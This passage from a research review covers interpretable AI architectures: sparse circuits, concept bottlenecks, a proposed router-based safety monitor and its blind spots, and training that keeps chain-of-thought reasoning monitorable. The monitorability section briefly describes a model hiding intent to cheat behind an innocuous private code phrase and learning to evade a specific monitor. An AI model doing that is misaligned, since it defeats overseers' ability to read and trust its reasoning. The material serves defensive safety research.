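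This is encouraging, but it compares sparse models only with other sparse models. Whether the tax falls with scale depends on the compute multiplier against dense models. With current methods, the hardware processes the zeros too, so doubling a model's width takes roughly four times the computation. Suppose a sparse model takes 100 units of compute to train and predicts as well as a dense model that takes 1. Doubling its width raises that 100 to about 400. If the wider model predicts as well as a dense model that takes 2 units, the multiplier has risen from 100 to 200, even though the frontier has moved outward. If it predicts as well as a dense model that takes 8, the multiplier has fallen to 50. Gao and colleagues give one broad range for the multiplier and no figures for how it changes with size, so either is possible.

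Training on more data didn't have the same benefit. It improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so it didn't improve the tradeoff between prediction quality and circuit size. This matters because developers usually scale data and model size together.

The trend has also been shown only for small models. Gao and colleagues say that preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains a challenge. They hope eventually to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, which had thousands of times as many parameters. Larger models may also do things that have no simple description. Even on optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours to produce enormous circuits that only automated tools could interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability,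 repeats both the size limit and the concern about compute. As of October 2026, there appears to be no larger weight-sparse language model.

### When a small circuit is the wrong one

The 16-fold figure also depends on whether pruning finds the circuit the model actually uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

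Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. By choosing which nodes to switch off, the program can apparently assemble a circuit that the full model doesn't use.

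Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". If the two people are always of opposite sex, a model can choose the pronoun by matching the sex of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names were of the same sex, so it couldn't have been relying on the opposite-sex rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times on opposite-sex pairs, with different random starting points. Of the 77 circuits that did the task well enough, many followed the opposite-sex rule and got the same-sex sentences wrong.

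Drori set switched-off nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, but later thought that averages might have given a more faithful picture, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. As Drori says, the findings are therefore a criticism of pruning, not of sparse training. But they leave it unclear how much of the 16-fold advantage would remain under a stricter test. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect check and that their circuits don't meet the most demanding standard, which would let researchers give an irrelevant node any value it normally takes.

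### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) tests whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model handles. It uses no pruning.

They set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and proposes up to 100 rules, each a short Python function that answers yes or no for every token. To score a rule, let L be the model's normal loss, L_off the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_rule the loss with the weight active only where the rule says yes. Then

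recovery = (L_off − L_rule) / (L_off − L)

A recovery of 1 means that all of the weight's useful effect comes from the tokens the rule picks out. The *inverse* is the same calculation with the weight active only on the other tokens, and it should be close to 0. The score is the lower of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The limit is needed because a rule that applied to every token would have a recovery of 1 without explaining anything. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the rule "the token is *import* or *from*" had a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0.

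A rule might reflect coincidences in the passages it came from, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each rule on new text. The strictest measure requires the average score over ten new samples to pass the threshold reliably. All figures below exclude zero weights.

| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
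| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives the share of weights with such an explanation as 12 to 31%, which doesn't match the strict figures of 9.6% and 15.0%. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. The sparse model's share of explainable weights is about six times the other's. OpenAI's model may have an advantage because it was trained on Python, which has many fixed keywords that suit simple rules. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but not the order of the four models.

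Sparse training makes individual weights easier to explain, even without pruning. But about 85% or more of the nonzero weights fail the strict test. Some may have a clear role that a rule about nearby tokens can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. For the weights that pass, the rule describes when the weight matters but not what it does. These rules can still add detail. For example, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and the rules for several of them pick out numbers of different lengths.

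### Bridges to an existing model

*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two ways around the high compute requirements of sparse models. Researchers could find more efficient ways to train readable models, or use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. Gao and colleagues began work on the second approach with *bridges*.

One method trains a sparse model alongside a finished dense one with the same number of layers. Before each attention layer and each MLP (the layers that contain the neurons), one bridge translates the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions with hybrids, which run the earlier layers of one model and the later layers of the other, connected by a bridge. If this works, a researcher can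 find a readable channel in the sparse model, change it, and transfer the change to the dense one.

Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel to indicate a single quotation mark. Translating this change to the dense model sharply raised its probability of closing the string with a single mark. In the second, they altered a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write the colon, but the effect was weaker.

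Bridges would let users keep the ordinary dense model and avoid the extra compute of running a sparse one, but somebody would still have to train a sparse model as capable as the dense one. Gao and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive for a leading model across all of its training data. They suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of situations that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusal. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and two successful interventions in a tiny model are limited evidence that the sparse model computes things the same way as the dense one.

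### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

A network can also be sparse in its activity, keeping all its connections while only a few neurons respond to any given token. Barez and colleagues describe an early attempt at this, an activation function called SoLU that makes the most active neurons suppress the rest. More neurons came to represent a single concept each, but the suppressed ones still carried mixtures of features at low strength, and a later step in the network could amplify them again. Part of the apparent gain in readability came from moving the mixing to where it was harder to see.

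In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) set all but the K most active neurons in each MLP layer to zero. They trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories, varying K and the number of neurons. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, and only eight can be active at once. They measured readability by having a language model describe what each of 100 neurons responds to, then use the description alone to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one reached only 66.7%, so the improvement came mainly from the sparsity.

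The sparse model had eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss. Judging by the number of weights in each layer, it does three to six times as much computation per token, depending on whether the software skips the inactive neurons. That multiplier is far smaller than the one for weight sparsity, but this method also makes the model less legible than weight sparsity does, because the attention layers are unchanged and every neuron keeps all its connections. Restricting activity further, by cutting K from 64 to 8, takes only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss constant, according to the formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to their results. They suggest that larger models could tolerate this restriction, but all 35 of their models had the same depth and the same size of residual stream, so the experiment doesn't show how the number of extra neurons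 needed changes with scale.

A model can also be made sparse after it has been trained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes each attention head draw on fewer tokens. Circuits orders of magnitude smaller than before can then explain most of the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that the sparsified models perform almost as well as the originals. The method avoids training a sparse model from scratch, but it simplifies only the attention layers, so individual neurons still respond to mixtures of concepts.

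Ordinary dense models may also be easier to read than is usually assumed. Researchers usually interpret them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity as a combination of a few features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a dense model's own neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from these features. They did not compare dense models with weight-sparse ones, so the 16-fold gap may well remain, but researchers can read an existing model's neurons without training a new model or reducing capability.

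## Models that predict through named concepts or simple components

Weight-sparse transformers take at least a hundred times the compute of ordinary ones, but some researchers argue that a readable model need not be less capable. The best-known argument is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off.

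### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin made the claim mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and numbers of past arrests. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. A machine-learning program found three rules that do about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The short model also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

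Her explanation is that a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. She calls the set of all models whose accuracy falls within a chosen margin of the best one the *Rashomon set*. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. Her evidence that such sets are often large is that very different algorithms tend to perform about equally well on the same data. Small differences in accuracy can also be due to chance. On 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 79%.

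When many models predict an outcome about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable, but this isn't guaranteed. How many such models there are depends on the data. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on events that no table records, so many models will reach the same modest accuracy however many cases researchers collect. When the outcome is more predictable, additional data rule out more of the models. The argument therefore gives much less reason to expect that a simple model could match a language model trained on trillions of words.

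Someone also has to find the simple model. The program that produced the three rules minimizes

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, and the program needed mathematical shortcuts to solve the Florida problem in under a minute. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for a sparse structure took significantly longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax". On such problems, making a model legible may take more computing time without reducing accuracy.

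Rudin argues that legible models can even lead to better predictions once people act on what they read in them. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark with fixed data can't measure this gain, which also depends on analysts having the time and knowledge to look for such problems.

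### Additive models against black boxes

The strongest readable models for tables are *generalized additive models*. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) writes their structure as

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

Each f is a curve that shows how one feature changes the prediction, or a heat map that does the same for a pair of features. Suppose a model of loan default starts at −2, adds 0.5 for the applicant's age and adds 1.0 for two missed payments. The total of −0.5 corresponds to a default probability of about 38%, and the applicant can see how much each feature contributed. Nothing else enters the calculation, so the curves describe the model exactly.

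*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. It concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on such data. This means that interpretable models don't perform worse on every problem, though they may still perform worse on average.

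A larger benchmark does show an average loss. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ran 16 models, with extensive tuning, on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, reached an Elo rating of 1,292, against 1,532 for LightGBM, a black-box method that adds up many decision trees. This 240-point gap means that LightGBM should win on about 80% of datasets, though its margin is usually small. The best method on each dataset has, on average, 14.4% less error than EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM, which implies that EBM's error is very roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's. But EBM should beat an untuned random forest, another black box, on about 84% of datasets.

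The black boxes have improved since then. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 leaderboard covering 142 datasets, led by neural networks pretrained for tables in general. By the same calculation, LightGBM has about 15% more error than the leader on classification and 5% more on predicting quantities. The leaderboard doesn't include EBM, and its only additive models are plain linear ones. If EBM is still as accurate as it was in 2025, choosing it over the best black box now loses more accuracy than it did then.

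The readability of these additive models is also disputed. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the shapes EBM learns for pairs of features are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against domain knowledge. Koike restricts each pair to a simple hill-shaped surface. On six benchmarks, the restricted model was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. A model that people can follow, not just plot, may therefore lose somewhat more than EBM's 7%.

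Whether a readable model shows a loss can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a readable model built from an ordinary neural network with a sparse autoencoder. The table averages the paper's results, which the model's developers measured on seven datasets. The score is macro F1, which weights every category equally and has a maximum of 100.

| Model | Readable | Average score | Points behind XGBoost, by dataset |
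|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | No | 82.7 | – |
| Ordinary neural network | No | 80.6 | −0.1 to 7.2 |
| XNNTab | Yes | 80.9 | −0.2 to 6.4 |
| Single decision tree | Yes | 75.8 | 1.5 to 19.0 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 58.0 | 1.5 to 61.6 |

XNNTab does no worse than the kind of network it is based on, but scores 1.8 points lower than XGBoost. Logistic regression, one of the simple methods Rudin mentions, nearly matches XGBoost on one dataset and is useless on another.

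### Why tables are a favourable case

Additive models fail when the effect of one feature depends on many others. The smallest example is a lamp with two switches that is lit when exactly one of them is up. An additive model would need f₁(up) + f₂(down) = 1 and f₁(down) + f₂(up) = 1, so its four values must sum to 2. It would also need f₁(up) + f₂(up) = 0 and f₁(down) + f₂(down) = 0, so the same four values must sum to 0, and no curves can satisfy both. Adding a term for the pair of switches solves the problem, but a lamp with three such switches would need a term for all three, which a simple heat map can't show.

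*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that additive models gain interpretability but lose performance on datasets dominated by high-order interactions, where the effect of one input depends on several others. In a table, people have usually combined much of the raw data into meaningful columns already. For example, "number of missed payments" summarizes years of bank records. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels and 1.26 billion possible pairs of pixels, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Words have meanings, but "not" reverses the meaning of the words after it, and a pronoun may depend on a name several pages earlier.

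Rudin accepted that vision needs a different kind of readability. Her example is a network that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. These networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from. The final sum is simple, but a deep network has to compute the similarities.

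### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* model is split in the same way, using concepts that people choose in advance. One part maps the input to a list of named concepts, and another computes the answer from that list alone. A user can see which concepts led to an answer, correct any the model got wrong, and see how the answer changes.

The model's accuracy depends on its list of concepts. For example, a model might have to identify four bird species, each appearing in a quarter of the photographs, using a list that contains only "red breast" and "long tail".

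| Species | Red breast | Long tail | Curved beak (not on the list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| D | No | Yes | Yes |

Even with perfect concept detection, the model can't tell C from D. It gets all of A and B right and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 75%. An ordinary network could use the beak and reach 100%. The bottleneck also passes on every error in detecting the concepts. If an answer needs ten concepts and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time.

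Adding "curved beak" to the list would fix the example, but someone has to know that it is missing and label it in the training photographs. An easier remedy is a side channel, one or more unnamed numbers that pass from the image to the final step. The model can learn to use the channel for beak shape, which returns accuracy to 100%. But the channel can also carry other information. A single number can take four values, which is enough to identify the species, so the final step could ignore the named concepts. Those concepts would still describe the bird accurately, but they would not explain the decision. A user who corrected "red breast" might see no change in the answer.

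Information can leak even without a side channel. If the concept scores are continuous, the model could learn to give "long tail" a score of 0.91 for species C and 0.92 for species D. A person would read both as "yes", but the final step can use the difference to identify the species. Rounding the scores to yes or no prevents this leak but may lower accuracy.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the method in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. An ordinary network misidentified about 17.5% of the birds. A bottleneck model misidentified about 20% when they trained its two parts together, and 24% when they trained the parts separately. Joint training lets the concept scores adapt to the final task, which can improve accuracy through this kind of leakage. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck models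 were no worse than the ordinary network. Doctors already grade those X-rays by a short list of signs, so the concepts probably covered nearly everything relevant to the grade.

### Language models with a concept layer

Missing concepts are a much bigger problem for language models. Predicting the next word can depend on grammar, facts, tone and the plot of a story, and no list of concepts will cover them all. Developers therefore tend to keep a channel for information that the named concepts don't cover, and try to limit what passes through it.

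*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) covers an easy case and a hard one. The easy case is text classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Here the model can make its final decision from named concepts alone, and Sun and colleagues report accuracy competitive with ordinary models and sometimes higher. This result resembles those for tabular data, because there are few categories and the useful concepts are easy to list.

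The text-generation version adapts Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, and places unnamed units beside the concept layer. An added training objective penalizes the unnamed units for carrying information about the named concepts. This makes it harder for the model to bypass those concepts, and users can steer the text by changing the concepts' values. But information outside the named concepts still passes through the unnamed units. And because the experiment started from a finished black-box model, it can't show what it would take to train an equally capable readable model from scratch.

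The most useful comparison across model sizes is *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (2024), in which Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues trained models of protein sequences from scratch, with between 24 million and 3 billion parameters. The models have more than 700 named concepts, such as measurable chemical properties, and again an unnamed channel trained to carry different information. They predicted about as well as conventional protein models, so a model with a concept layer can be made more than a hundred times larger without an obvious loss in performance. Proteins are a favourable subject, though, because software can compute many of the concept labels directly from the sequence, which is not possible for concepts such as irony or deception.

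In all of these studies, the developers measured their own models, and none of the studies includes a compute multiplier. A small loss is hard to interpret in the generative models because a model that relied entirely on its unnamed channel would also match its baseline.

### Neurons that are easier to name

Anthropic tried to get readable units without choosing any concepts beforehand. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced SoLU, the activation function that makes a layer's strongest neurons suppress the others. It multiplies each neuron's input by that input's share in a softmax, a formula that gives most of the weight to the largest values:

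SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

If four neurons receive 5, 1, 1 and 1, SoLU returns about 4.7 for the first and 0.02 for each of the others. If all four receive 2, it returns 0.5 for each. A feature that occupies one neuron keeps almost all of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four keeps only a quarter. This pushes training toward giving each feature its own neuron.

Elhage and colleagues showed people the text that most activated each neuron, without revealing which model it came from. About 60% of neurons in the SoLU models had an apparent meaning, compared with about 35% in ordinary models, and the SoLU models predicted text about as well. But SoLU alone had lowered performance, and the researchers recovered it by adding a normalization step after the function. This step resembles a side channel because it can amplify the mixtures of features that SoLU suppresses, and it restored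 performance by letting through what the readable neurons left out.

### Compartments for dangerous capabilities

A monitor may not need to know every concept a model uses. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, propose a language model that shows only which kinds of ability it is using. They build on the mixture-of-experts design, common in large models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. These experts usually have no clear meaning. Watts and Sokol would label the training data by subject and steer dangerous material, such as virology or hacking, into designated modules. A general "commander" would process each token first and choose the modules, and a shared "interpreter" would turn their output into text.

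The monitor would watch which modules the router uses. Heavy use of the virology module might be harmless in a biology lesson, but heavy use alongside the modules for deception and long-term planning would raise an alarm, and the system could switch the virology module off. Reading the router takes almost no computing, whereas Watts and Sokol say that having a language model read another model's reasoning can add 20% to the cost of running the monitored model. They also expect the signal to be hard to fake, because a model that didn't use its virology module would lose most of its skill in virology.

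This holds only if the skill is stored nowhere else in the model. The commander and the interpreter handle every token, and Watts and Sokol include them partly because strict separation would hurt tasks that combine several subjects. The monitor would miss any dangerous knowledge stored in these shared parts, so they improve accuracy but weaken the guarantee, as a side channel does. A model might also combine harmless skills, such as general chemistry and planning, into a dangerous one. Later reinforcement learning could also move skills out of their compartments.

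The design was proposed in November 2026 without an experiment, so its effect on capability is unknown. Watts and Sokol mention a figure of about 6%, but it comes from a different method for confining knowledge to removable parts of a network, which its developers tested on small models. Watts and Sokol suggest comparing a small version of their design with a standard mixture-of-experts model that takes similar compute to train or run, and would count a gap of less than 10% on benchmarks as support. They also propose penalizing a model for using a labelled expert and checking whether the expert's skill disappears or moves to another part of the network.

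## Keeping written reasoning readable during training

A chain of thought is already text, so reading it does not require a new kind of network, as labelled compartments would. Language models learn to write ordinary language from their pretraining data, and they also use it in their reasoning. Reinforcement learning can make that reasoning less like ordinary language, and developers who want to prevent this may have to accept longer reasoning or slightly lower accuracy.

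### Why rewarding answers changes the writing

Korbak and colleagues point out that in earlier training methods, nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that people had written or rated. Reinforcement learning on outcomes does not keep the reasoning close to such text, because it rewards reasoning only as far as it leads to a right answer.

A common algorithm called GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt an advantage:

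advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If one of the right attempts switches to another language halfway through, the foreign words get the same advantage as the step that solved the problem. Training makes foreign words less likely only if they tend to appear in wrong attempts.

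Limits on length also push models toward less readable reasoning. Developers penalize long reasoning because every token costs money to generate, and the easiest words to drop are those that help a reader but not the model. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty might also make a model skip important steps.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained with almost no constraints on its reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

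### A reward for staying in one language

For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If English is the target language and 170 of 200 words are English, the language reward is 0.85. DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer entirely in English can never earn more than a right answer in mixed languages. The language reward matters most when the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong, because language is then the main difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences.

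DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward by training a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the language became steadily more mixed. With the reward, accuracy was comparable on a mathematics benchmark and slightly lower on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek shows the sizes of these differences only in graphs. It judged the loss acceptable because people preferred the more readable text.

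This directly measures the capability lost to legibility, but in a model with about a hundredth of R1's 671 billion parameters. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the language reward, because R1 was also trained on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and went through further stages of training.

### Whether unreadable text helps

If unreadable text helps a model to think, suppressing it should lower accuracy. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examines this in 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and another reasoning model, QwQ, often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their reasoning, then gave coherent final responses. Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. R1 wrote illegible text despite its language reward, which even a string of random English words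 would earn in full.

Reinforcement learning probably caused the strange text. Jose notes that the model R1 and R1-Zero started from almost never produced it. The text appeared mostly in the later parts of the reasoning. It might be a meaningless product of unstable training, or the model might be using it to reason. It might also be vestigial, meaning that the words don't contribute to the reasoning but training reinforced them because they appeared in successful attempts.

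Two of Jose's tests examined whether illegible reasoning helps a model perform. When a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy dropped heavily, so the illegible parts seem to have been useful. But deleting passages also leaves gaps that the model never saw in training, and a readable version of the same passages might have worked just as well. The other test compared many responses to the same question and found no real correlation between illegibility and performance. This test is better evidence of how much capability a model would lose by reasoning legibly, because it holds the question fixed. Models write less legibly on harder questions, so a comparison across different questions would make illegible reasoning look worse than it is. Jose concludes that the illegible text is probably meaningful but may not be much more effective than legible text.

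Researchers disagree about how much of the text is illegible. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the R1 experiment on graduate-level science questions with the same code, changing only the company that hosted the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the original responses had scored above 7. Another researcher commented on the paper that they had also had difficulty reproducing the R1 results. Some of the illegible text may therefore have come from how one company ran the model rather than from its training. The rerun covered only R1, so it does not contradict the results for R1-Zero and QwQ.

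Training conditions also affect legibility. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* trained small models derived from R1 on mathematics, varying the randomness of their sampling, the penalty for departing from the original model and the length limit. Several set-ups, especially those with high randomness, produced nonsensical tokens but still reached high accuracy. Models can evidently perform well with either nonsensical or readable text, and none of these experiments found that the nonsense gave a model an advantage. This fits the small loss that DeepSeek measured.

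### The price of not penalizing length

Length is more expensive. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, to reason more briefly. For each question the model wrote eight responses. If all eight were right, any response longer than the median lost

(its length − median length) / (maximum length − median length)

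from its reward. With a median of 600 tokens and a maximum of 1,000, an 800-token response would lose 0.5. If any response was wrong, there was no penalty, which should have protected accuracy on questions the model found hard.

The table shows results on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and AIME. A language model rated legibility and coverage on the 0-to-4 scales that Emmons and colleagues devised, and the monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings.

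| Training with the length penalty | GPQA accuracy | GPQA median tokens | GPQA monitorability | AIME accuracy | AIME median tokens | AIME monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 881 | 3.79 | 77.9% | 2,646 | 3.87 |
| 100 steps | 46.5% | 367 | 3.62 | 60.8% | 1,583 | 3.73 |
| 200 steps | 44.3% | 261 | 3.48 | 58.8% | 1,255 | 3.63 |

Without this penalty, the model uses 3.4 times as many reasoning tokens on GPQA and 2.1 times as many on AIME, but its reasoning leaves out fewer steps and its answers are more accurate. The penalty's 19-point loss on AIME is large, even for a test with only 60 problems, although Anwar and colleagues call its effect on performance slight. For this model, longer reasoning improved capability and made monitoring easier, so the only drawback of keeping it was the extra tokens. A gentler penalty might have saved many of those tokens with less harm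 to accuracy and monitoring.

Longer reasoning isn't always easier to monitor, however. Xiong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different caps on response length. Its average monitoring score (g-mean²) was 0.36 with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a cap of 8,192. On code, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.30. The lower cap therefore improved monitoring but slightly reduced capability. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a high cap encourages diffuse, repetitive reasoning.

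The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different length incentives and different measures. A cap discourages rambling but doesn't reward shortening a response that already fits. The penalty in the other experiment kept rewarding shorter correct answers. Anwar and colleagues rated whether the text contained the steps behind the answer, while Xiong and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect that a planted hint had influenced the answer. A short chain of thought can do well on the second measure by mentioning the hint and poorly on the first because it omits half the derivation.

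### When monitorability improves by itself

Ordinary training on outcomes sometimes makes reasoning more monitorable, an effect Xiong and colleagues call a "free gift". The size of the improvement depended heavily on the training data. Instruction-following problems, in which a model earns reward by meeting stated requirements that a program can check, helped most. The table gives the highest average g-mean² that each model reached.

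| Training data | 4-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Mathematics, code and science, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Training on instruction following alone considerably lowered the smaller model's performance on other tasks, while most other mixtures improved it. The run in the last row also had the advantage of more training, with 1,200 steps against 800 for the others. Each figure is the best of many checkpoints, so chance inflates them all somewhat.

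The difficulty of the training problems had a large effect on monitorability. Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on problems it usually solved, problems it usually failed, or a mixture. Average g-mean² was 0.39 after easy problems, 0.36 after the mixture and 0.21 after hard ones. On mathematics, the model trained on hard problems scored 0.06. That model also performed worse, so avoiding problems far beyond its reach would not have reduced capability in this experiment. The same models were also less monitorable when tested on harder questions.

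Part of the improvement may be less valuable than it appears. Higher scores came with more predictable text, more attention to the prompt and, usually, less attention from the answer to the reasoning. A model could therefore score well by mentioning the hint in its prompt, without relying on the rest of what it wrote. To check this, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and recorded whether the final answer changed to match. This measure agreed strongly with g-mean² on most tasks for the 4-billion-parameter model, but the agreement was uneven for the smaller model.

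These findings are compatible with the reports of illegible text. Most of Xiong and colleagues' runs lasted 800 steps, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. R1-Zero trained for 13 times as many steps, with responses of up to 65,536 tokens by the end. A short run may teach a model to state what influenced its answer, while a much longer one may still gradually shift its writing away from ordinary language. OpenAI has measured how monitorability changes as it scales up reinforcement learning on its own models.

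### Training for monitorability directly

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately train for monitorability, as they already do for helpfulness. The researchers can't label every kind of misbehaviour in advance, so they reward reasoning that is informative about the output in general. They increase the *mutual information* between the reasoning and the output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already seen the prompt.

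For each prompt, the model writes a group of attempts, each with its own reasoning and output. The training program then calculates how probable each output would be after every chain of thought in the group. The reward for an attempt is

(1 / output length) × log(probability after its own reasoning / average probability over all the reasoning in the group)

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the probability were 0.8 after all four, the reward would be zero, because a monitor would learn nothing about the output from reading one chain of thought instead of another.

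Two additions keep the model from gaming this reward. The program caps the highest rewards in each group, so training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalizes the model for changing what it outputs after a given chain of thought. Without that penalty, a model could raise its score with a private code, for example by using "first, check the units" to mean that it will cheat. The method uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to evade a particular one.

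Anwar and colleagues applied this training to GPT-OSS-120B without a length penalty. The table shows the results under the looser of two limits on how far the outputs could change.

| Test | Accuracy before and after | Median tokens before and after | Monitorability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 50.4% → 49.6% | 881 → 1,269 | 3.79 → 3.84 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 78.6% → 79.0% | 258 → 347 | 3.96 → 3.97 |
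| AIME (mathematics) | 77.9% → 80.8% | 2,646 → 3,331 | 3.87 → 3.88 |

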